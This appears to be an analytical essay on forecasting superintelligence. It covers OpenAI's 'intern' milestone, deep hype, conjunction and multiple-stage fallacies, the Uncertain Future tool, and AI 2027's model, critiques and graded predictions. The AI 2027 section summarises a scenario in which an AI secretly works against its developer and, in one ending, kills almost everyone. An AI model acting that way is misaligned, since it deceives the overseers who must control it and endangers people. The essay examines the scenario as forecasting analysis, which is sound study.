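OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first milestone, the intern. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent, so one agent per employee running day and night would give about the same figure. Before June, total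 agent time had been lower than human time.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), a report in *Fortune*, describes the figure as three days of "research output". This overstates the result, because OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not how much useful work they did, and an agent can spend hours on a bad idea.

OpenAI is fairly open about the intern's limits. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what its agents write, and people still set priorities, judge results and decide which systems to scale up. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to be slower than they suggest, because the tasks hardest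 to automate will become bottlenecks.

### What a met target shows

The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The definition also has no pass mark, such as a success rate on a fixed set of tasks. An outside examiner could have judged the same evidence differently.

However, the definition dates back to at least March 2026, when Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, in *MIT Technology Review*, described the intern as a system for tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI also met the date despite pausing some training for about two weeks that summer after a security incident. It evidently had a good idea of what it could build in eleven months.

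A met target is weaker evidence of predictability if a company with little foresight would probably have met it too. Suppose a company with good foresight about its technology meets 90 per cent of its targets, and one with little foresight meets 30 per cent. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that a company has good foresight should become 75 per cent confident after seeing it meet one target. But a company can choose goals it is already close to, define them loosely and move staff and computers onto whatever is late. If these advantages let a company with little foresight meet 70 per cent of its targets, the same success raises confidence only to about 56 per cent.

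OpenAI's meeting the target is better evidence that the company could control its progress than that it could predict it. Heaven reported that OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star", and the company could direct much of its money and talent towards that goal. The chip roadmap worked in the same way on a larger scale. Because OpenAI reached this milestone on time partly by working towards it, its success does not support the view that milestones arrive whatever people do.

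Success in 2026 would also be weak evidence that OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, which is close to what the intern lacks. The goal has already become less definite. In a plan published in June 2026, OpenAI kept the date but said only that AI systems may by then be doing a substantial part of the research alongside its staff, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). OpenAI could meet that version of the goal even if people still chose every research question.

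### Deep hype

OpenAI released the June plan on the day it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and 新智元 doubted that this was a coincidence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a general theory of such announcements. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Because nobody can check that promise yet, deep hype can attract money and attention for much longer.

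The theory also accounts for uncertain dates. In 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, while Dario Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. In 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave 2030 as the date AGI would begin. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. On this view, promoters who say AGI is close can urge investors to hurry and governments to stay out of the way. If they also say the date is uncertain and perhaps distant, nobody can hold them to account. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a 2025 funding round whose stated purposes included AGI research.

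The theory's account of incentives is plausible, but the paper does not show that those incentives produced the dates. It interprets public statements and does not test whether executives give earlier dates when they are about to raise money, or earlier dates than comparable experts with no commercial interest. Many of its examples come from different people, who may just disagree with one another. One example fits the theory badly. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2023, after many funding cycles, he gave about the same date.

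Sincere belief explains much of the same evidence. Good and Solomonoff published dates decades before anyone could use them to raise billions. OpenAI's intern target also differs from deep hype, because it came due within a year and the company reported evidence that outsiders could criticise. The evidence for the policy argument is also mixed, since OpenAI now says governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, although companies may prefer rules they helped to write.

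Investors looking for enormous returns will tend to fund founders who expect AGI soon, so the leaders of the best-funded companies will predict early dates even if each one is honest. That is a good reason not to treat their agreement as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on the same day that the company published its progress towards the 2028 target. He warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reported that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. If companies do slow down, or governments adopt one of the proposals to slow AI, OpenAI may miss its March 2028 target without having misjudged the technology.

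In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can be accurate even though people react to it, provided that the reaction is smooth enough and the forecaster knows what it will be. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but governments delay it by half a year for each year that the published date falls before 2040. Publishing a forecast of 2030 would then delay it to 2035, but a forecast of about April 2033 would come true, because it would cause a delay of just over three years.

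Sudden reactions to a forecast can make an accurate public forecast impossible. For example, superintelligence might be due in 2030 unless governments intervene, and governments might impose a ten-year delay only if the published date is before 2035. A published date before 2035 would then move the arrival to 2040, while a later date would leave it at 2030, so every public forecast would be wrong.

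When people are warned of an event and it doesn't happen, it is often hard to tell whether they prevented it or it was never going to happen. Chip engineers once expected the standard way of printing circuits to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive alternatives. According to Mollick, gradual improvements kept the old method going for decades. The warning may have encouraged some of those improvements, or engineers may have underestimated the method.

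The year 2000 computer problem is a better-known case. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. But those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, which may partly explain why they had so few failures.

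Ordinary scoring can reward complacency in such cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 60 per cent chance if nobody acts and 10 per cent if people do, and thinks there is an even chance that they will act. Her overall forecast is 35 per cent. If people act and the disaster does not happen, her Brier score is 0.35², or about 0.12. Someone who dismissed the danger and said 5 per cent gets a much better score of 0.0025, even if the first forecaster's warning prompted people to act.

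Scoring only the 10 per cent forecast would be fairer to her, but it would leave the 60 per cent forecast untested. Scientists can sometimes test that kind of forecast with a model. For example, they know enough about how certain gases destroy ozone to estimate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the 1987 treaty restricting those gases. Nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence, and nobody can observe what would have happened if developers had ignored the warnings.

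## Are detailed scenarios less likely than they seem?

Every detail added to a story about the future is one more thing that can turn out wrong, so a longer story is less likely to come true in full. The conjunction rule of probability theory makes this exact. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last factor is at most 1, so A and B together can never be more probable than A alone.

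The fixed-sequence view combines claims about arrival, order, dates and the end state, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that superintelligence will arrive, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that the milestones will happen on the predicted dates, can give the whole view at most a 10 per cent chance.

### Why detail is persuasive

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a less detailed version of it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment in which 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second answer. That answer cannot be the more likely one, because every feminist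 bank teller is also a bank teller.

When the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of another group still rated it less likely than the feminist bank teller. This wording made clear that the bank teller could be a feminist, whereas the earlier students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake.

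Another of their experiments more closely resembles reading a scenario about AI. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody could have misread the shorter statement by comparing it with the longer one.

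Tversky and Kahneman argue that the invasion makes the diplomatic break seem more likely by supplying a cause. People can easily judge how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that high estimate raises their estimate of both events happening. Good scenario writers routinely supply causes, so each improvement to the story can make it more convincing but less probable.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary life. The wording also strongly affects the error rate. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked about numbers of men out of 100, only 25 per cent did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer emphasized this kind of result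 in the 1990s, in a long dispute with Kahneman and Tversky that Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A reader can apply the same method to a scenario by imagining 100 possible futures and asking how many of them contain every event in it.

### A ten-step scenario

Suppose a scenario reaches superintelligence in ten steps. A company automates programming and then AI research, a foreign government steals its best model, the two countries start a race, and so on. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For the whole scenario to have a 50 per cent chance, each step would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

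The remaining 89 per cent covers every other future, most of which nobody has written down. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

The 11 per cent is the chance that the whole story happens. Its ending could be more likely, because superintelligence could arrive without the theft or the race. If four of the ten steps are unnecessary and the other six each keep their 80 per cent chance, the ending has at least a 26 per cent chance.

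### The multiple-stage fallacy

People can also use a chain of steps to make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages of the contest that Trump would have to survive and gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 per cent.

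By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent, and he won the nomination.

Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people forget how much earlier successes should raise their estimates of later ones. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a candidate has broad appeal that experts have missed. If he has it, he has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of six stages, and otherwise only 40 per cent. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 50 per cent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). But his chance of passing all six is about 11 per cent, seven times what you would get by multiplying six 50 per cent chances together. If he passes the first four, he very probably has the appeal, and his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent.

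The same can happen with AI. If AI had already automated the rest of AI research, some of the bottlenecks that worry people today would probably have turned out to be weaker than expected. It would then be more likely than it may seem today that AI could also take over the choice of which experiments to run.

Yudkowsky also argues that people overlook alternative routes. If a step has an 80 per cent chance of happening in the expected way, and another way works three times out of four when that fails, the step's real chance is 95 per cent. Overlooking the alternatives at each of ten such steps lowers the estimated chance that all ten happen from about 60 per cent to 11 per cent.

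Third, he argues that people avoid very high and very low probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Suppose an event really has a 90 per cent chance, and a sceptic divides it into ten necessary steps. The steps would need to average about 99 per cent each. Anyone who is uncomfortable going above 95 per cent will conclude that the event has about a 60 per cent chance, and the sceptic can lower the figure further by listing more steps.

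Trump's victory alone does not prove that 2 per cent was a bad estimate, since unlikely things happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another account of the argument, accepts that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. The gap between 25 and 74 per cent after four stages is better evidence that the estimate was bad. Silver himself drew a different lesson. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that he thought his biggest mistake was presenting subjective odds as percentages without a statistical model behind them. He had not built one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too little data.

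### When to multiply

Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to reason this way. His most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of only one plausible route, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. But he admitted that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75 per cent chance of failure. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and fully take in what they would mean.

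Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the success rates of successive steps to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and that this works much better than guessing the total. It works because a company can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so each rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. Nobody has such records for the steps to superintelligence, so a forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and then estimate the chance of the next one.

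*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* shows how difficult that is. The forecast divides the arrival of cheap, broadly capable AGI into ten steps involving software, hardware and politics. The steps have estimated chances between 16 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 0.4 per cent. A critic objected that some of the steps were strongly correlated, such as a fall in the cost of running AGI and a huge expansion of chip production. A co-author agreed but replied that the estimates already allowed for this, and that the 46 per cent chance for chip production would otherwise have been much lower.

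That answer is fair for chips, but less so for the political steps. The forecast gives a 62 per cent chance that something such as regulation, war or a pandemic derails progress. But if all the software and hardware steps had succeeded by 2043, most of the years in which a war could have stopped them would already have passed. The chance of derailment should then be much lower than it appears from today.

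*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is to list many ways something could happen and slightly overestimate the chance of each. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. If each route's true chance is 2 per cent, the combined chance is only 18 per cent. Vinge's argument that the variety of routes makes the Singularity more likely has this weakness, since a single unsolved problem could block several of them.

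Yudkowsky's reply is therefore strongest against people who use a long list of steps to argue that superintelligence won't arrive. It supports the fixed-sequence view much less, because an alternative route makes the ending more likely but breaks the sequence. Correlation between milestones does make the sequence somewhat more likely, mostly for technical milestones that depend on the same progress. It helps less with political events such as a theft or a treaty, because these depend on particular people, and technical successes reveal little about what those people will do. Setting dates makes the sequence even harder to predict correctly, because a delay at one milestone usually delays the later ones too.

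### Replacing the story with a range

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted analysis that supported each detail separately, rather than stories that invent interesting ones. Its researchers Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) proposed a way to do this in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They criticized the best-known futurists for concentrating on a single scenario when there were enough uncertain factors to call for a great many. Kurzweil, for example, gave date ranges without saying how probable they were. Citing Tversky and Kahneman, they warned that even experts become too confident in a future they can easily picture, and that policymakers then neglect "everything else".

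Their alternative was The Uncertain Future, the web tool for combining guesses about different technologies. It asked users for separate estimates of such things as:

- whether human-level AI is possible at all without biological parts;
- how long Moore's law will continue;
- how much computing power a working model of the brain would need;
- how likely a nuclear war or similar disaster is;
- whether people will find ways to increase human intelligence and so speed up science.

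Users had to draw a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is, rather than enter only the most likely value. The tool displayed experts' opinions next to many of the questions for users who wanted to rely on them. According to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most of the distributions were lognormal. This shape suits quantities for which estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, such as the computing power needed to copy a brain.

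The tool combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayes net, a set of linked variables in which the state of one affects how quickly another is likely to change. If people became more intelligent, for instance, AI research would speed up. The model ran until human-level AI arrived, a catastrophe happened or the year reached 2070, and it produced a probability for each outcome over time. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users found their answers gave less than half of the total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one. Two people who disagreed about when AI would arrive could also compare their answers to find which assumption caused the disagreement.

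The tool's biggest simplification was treating a user's uncertainties as independent, which is close to the first error in Yudkowsky's list. Its makers pointed out that if a working copy of the brain needs every neuron, it will require both more computing power and better scanning, so the uncertainties about the two are linked.

Assuming independence makes very early and very late dates look too unlikely. Suppose a brain copy needs both the computers and the scans, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being ready unusually early. The chance that both are ready early is 1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if they always arrive together. Now suppose AI can come by either of two routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of being unfinished in 2070. The chance that neither has worked by then is 9 per cent if they are independent, but 30 per cent if they succeed or fail together.

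The makers admitted other shortcuts. In the model, more intelligent people sped up AI research but not the arrival of new dangers or further increases in intelligence. Users could set only the centre and width of most distributions, because a more flexible model would have been too complicated for a web page. The model also stopped when human-level AI appeared, so it did not cover takeoff.

Wide distributions can't make up for a badly chosen list of variables either. The tool distinguished AI that copied the brain from AI that programmers would design using a theory of intelligence. Today's language models fit neither description well, because they borrow only loosely from the brain and were built without such a theory. Even a user who drew every curve sensibly in 2009 would have had no place to enter the approach that worked.

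The tool's makers sensibly advised anyone breaking a forecast into parts to estimate the whole directly as well. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong. For example, someone whose probabilities for ten steps multiply to 1 per cent, but who directly estimates a 25 per cent chance of the outcome, has either missed a connection between the steps or overestimated the whole.

### What an improbable scenario is good for

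More useful forecasts are often less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman compared a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent with one that it will be between 3 and 12. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may help more with a decision. A scenario takes this trade-off much further, gaining detail but losing most of its probability.

Detail exposes a scenario's assumptions. A month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 must specify who has which AI, what it can do and who tries to stop it, while a vaguer forecast can say that AI will "transform security" without explaining what that means. Buterin could object to the weakness of everyone else's defences only because AI 2027 was specific about both sides, and the argument that followed was more useful than a dispute over the date.

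Scenarios, even unlikely ones, also help people find gaps in plans. A fire drill might assume that a fire starts in the kitchen at eleven on a Tuesday morning. That exact fire will almost certainly never happen, but the drill can still reveal a locked exit that would be dangerous in any fire. Similarly, an AI company may plan to shut down its model if the model becomes dangerous. A scenario in which a foreign government has already stolen a copy shows that the plan is incomplete, and the same gap exists if the thief is a criminal gang or an employee.

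Groups can look for such gaps together. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveys methods ranging from novels to expert polls and concludes that none can reliably predict the future of AI. He is most hopeful about realistic role-play, in which participants take opposing parts, such as rival governments or companies, and respond to one another's moves. Unlike characters written by a lone author, who can be made to cooperate with the plot, opposing players will look for ways to ruin a plan. Avin's work led to a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising. He notes that such exercises need skilled organisers and depend heavily on what the participants know.

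Avin also warns that a popular story can crowd out others. Fiction has to entertain, so it favours extremes and gives AI a body, usually a robot's, which draws attention away from systems that have none. Serious scenarios have a milder version of the same problem, because people usually remember the most dramatic one. Avin recommends judging the stories in circulation as a whole, asking which get too much attention and which possibilities nobody has explored. For superintelligence, a planner could start by checking whether a plan works in more than one of these three scenarios: AI research speeds itself up, a shortage of computing power holds it back, or governments stop it for a decade.

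## How has AI 2027, a month-by-month timetable, fared?

*AI 2027* is one of the few timetables to superintelligence with enough near-term detail to check as the months pass. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 and described it as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had backgrounds in AI policy, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

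The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but predicted controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in writing.

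The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can run errands but are unreliable |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in history |
| Early 2026 | AI does much of OpenBrain's coding |
| Mid-2026 | China's government brings its AI companies together |
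| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman coder |
| September 2027 | AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals that the newest AI may be working against OpenBrain |
| End of 2027 | AI reaches or approaches superintelligence |

After the leak, a committee has to decide whether to keep using the suspect AI, and the story splits. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to AI that is easier to monitor and manages to align it. Power then rests with a few dozen technology leaders and American officials, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors wrote the slowdown ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they recommended neither ending.

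### The most likely year and the median

None of AI 2027's writers thought superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of 2027. In November 2025, they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 per cent chance, were somewhat later. Alexander had said this at the launch. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and they kept the earlier date partly because it would have been "annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events had a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

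The most likely year can come before the median because delays can be much longer than any time saved. A project that should take a year might run four years late, but it can't finish more than a year early. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the related criticism that a story built by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step will leave out the wars, scandals and new laws that delay real projects. It calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", but accepts that adding any particular disaster would have made the scenario even less likely.

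The effect can be large. Suppose a story has ten independent steps whose lengths follow a lognormal distribution, like those in The Uncertain Future, with a most likely value of two months and a median of three. A writer who gives every step its most likely length will finish the story in 20 months, but the most likely total is about 34 months and the median is about 36. AI 2027 also had a separate forecasting model that did not work this way, so the criticism applies more to its story than to its estimates.

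### How the original model worked

The model forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone that the story places in March 2027. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, by Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch, uses a very demanding definition of this milestone. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. Each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would therefore have 3,000 agents, which together could do as much coding as 90,000 engineers as fast as its best one, if the work could be divided perfectly.

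The simpler of two methods extended METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time instead of half. It went roughly as follows:

1. Start from the best public model of March 2025, which had a time horizon of about 15 minutes.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
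3. Choose how quickly the time horizon doubles. Their central guess was every 4.5 months.
4. Choose the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to a constant doubling time, 45 per cent to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent to each taking 10 per cent longer.
5. Add a few months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract a little because companies have better models than they release.
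6. Shorten the result because AI would speed up AI research along the way.

A computer repeated this many times with different values drawn from the forecasters' ranges, which produced a probability for each date.

The second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, began with RE-Bench, a set of numerically scored AI research tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best human on eight-hour tasks. They then listed what such an AI would still lack, such as the ability to work in very large codebases or without clear feedback, and estimated how long each gap would take to close. Lifland's central estimates were about 18 months for longer tasks and 25 months for everything else, at the 2024 rate of progress.

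This second method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. When they allowed for factors outside the model, their medians became 2030, 2028 and 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters said they added about a year because governments might intervene and companies might have setbacks or not make a superhuman coder their top priority.

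### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published a very long critique of the model after reading its code. The main target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, this total approaches 10 × T but never exceeds it. With T at 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value or the level a superhuman coder needs. The figures below leave out the later adjustments and count a month as about 167 working hours.

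| Starting time horizon | Level needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be useless, yet on the accelerating curve it would become a superhuman coder just eight months later than an AI starting at 15 minutes. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond starting point in the full simulation, which mixes all the curves. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

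Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but defended acceleration in general. He argued that someone who can complete a 100-year project probably needs few extra skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten days may require learning to plan. He added that without this kind of acceleration, the rest of the model would still give more than a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

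Lifland's argument supports a curve that bends upwards at long time horizons, but it gives much less support to one that was already bending at 15 minutes. METR had only 11 data points, too few to show whether the curve was bending that early. When titotal fitted two curves to those points, each with three adjustable numbers, both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months.

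Two of titotal's other objections were that the model didn't match its description. The forecasters had written that algorithms were improving 3 to 30 per cent faster than they would have without AI tools. But when titotal ran the model's equation backwards, it implied that AI progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. The description of the second method also included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland saw nothing wrong with adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but agreed that they should have made clear they had done so.

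The AI 2027 website and its authors' social media posts also showed a mistaken graph, in which a smooth curve rose through METR's data to a superhuman coder in 2027. The graph put one point at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out two early AI models. Its caption described each doubling as 15 per cent easier than the last, but the forecasting model used 10 per cent. The curve did not come from that model. Lifland compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, found it unrepresentative and apologised.

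The authors paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland was already working on a new version, which allowed for uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure and let the acceleration begin later. Its median was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, and it still gave a chance of about 25 to 40 per cent by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* says the change lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly".

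Lifland still considered the model the least bad one available, and asked what people should use instead. titotal declined to offer another and recommended plans that work across a very wide range of dates. I think titotal was right that the model added little to its authors' judgement.

The simulation's dates depended mostly on numbers the forecasters had picked, so the simulation is better evidence of what they believed than of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their judgement still deserved some weight, given Kokotajlo's record.

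### Grading the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the story with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it calculates a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. It estimates the overall pace at roughly 0.65.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
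| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A typical run of the model that matches the story | 1.04 times that pace |

The SWE-bench miss was worse than it looks, because the best score was already 72 per cent when the team made the prediction. AI achieved less than a fifth of the expected gain. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, expecting 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81.

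Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of the model's real trajectory but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the mistaken graph. Anyone who relied on the graph would therefore have concluded that AI was well behind schedule.

Most of the story's descriptions also held up. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could book a trip or order food, and few people used them. Coding agents became more independent and earned a lot of money, but fewer people gave them instructions through workplace chat programs than the story had predicted. Computing power grew about as expected overall, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released before the story.

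AI 2027 did worst at predicting how much AI would speed up the work of AI companies, which matters most to the rest of its story. By the team's own scoring, this was only about 17 per cent of what the story had predicted. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the speedup at the end of the year was about what they had originally estimated for the start.

At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months. The takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

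They later raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 per cent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the increase may be because the August grading left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss.

By August the team could also grade the predictions for the first half of 2026, and they considered the section on coding automation very accurate. Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on one broad index, close to the six months in the story. But there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the section "China Wakes Up". The team's largest numerical error was about how important the public considers AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. AI companies also had weaker security than OpenBrain has in the story.

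### Dates that moved both ways

While events were running somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario, its authors kept changing their forecasts. Most of these forecasts concern the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The automated coder is similar to the superhuman coder but slightly easier to achieve.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
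|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

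The dates moved later at first, mainly because a new model published in December 2025 assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons why the forecasts moved to earlier dates in April. METR had revised its measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 were continuing the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months, although it reflects a new opinion about the time horizon required rather than faster progress.

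In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that depends less on such opinions. It uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would give November 2027.

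Estimates based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have favoured their existing views without realising it.

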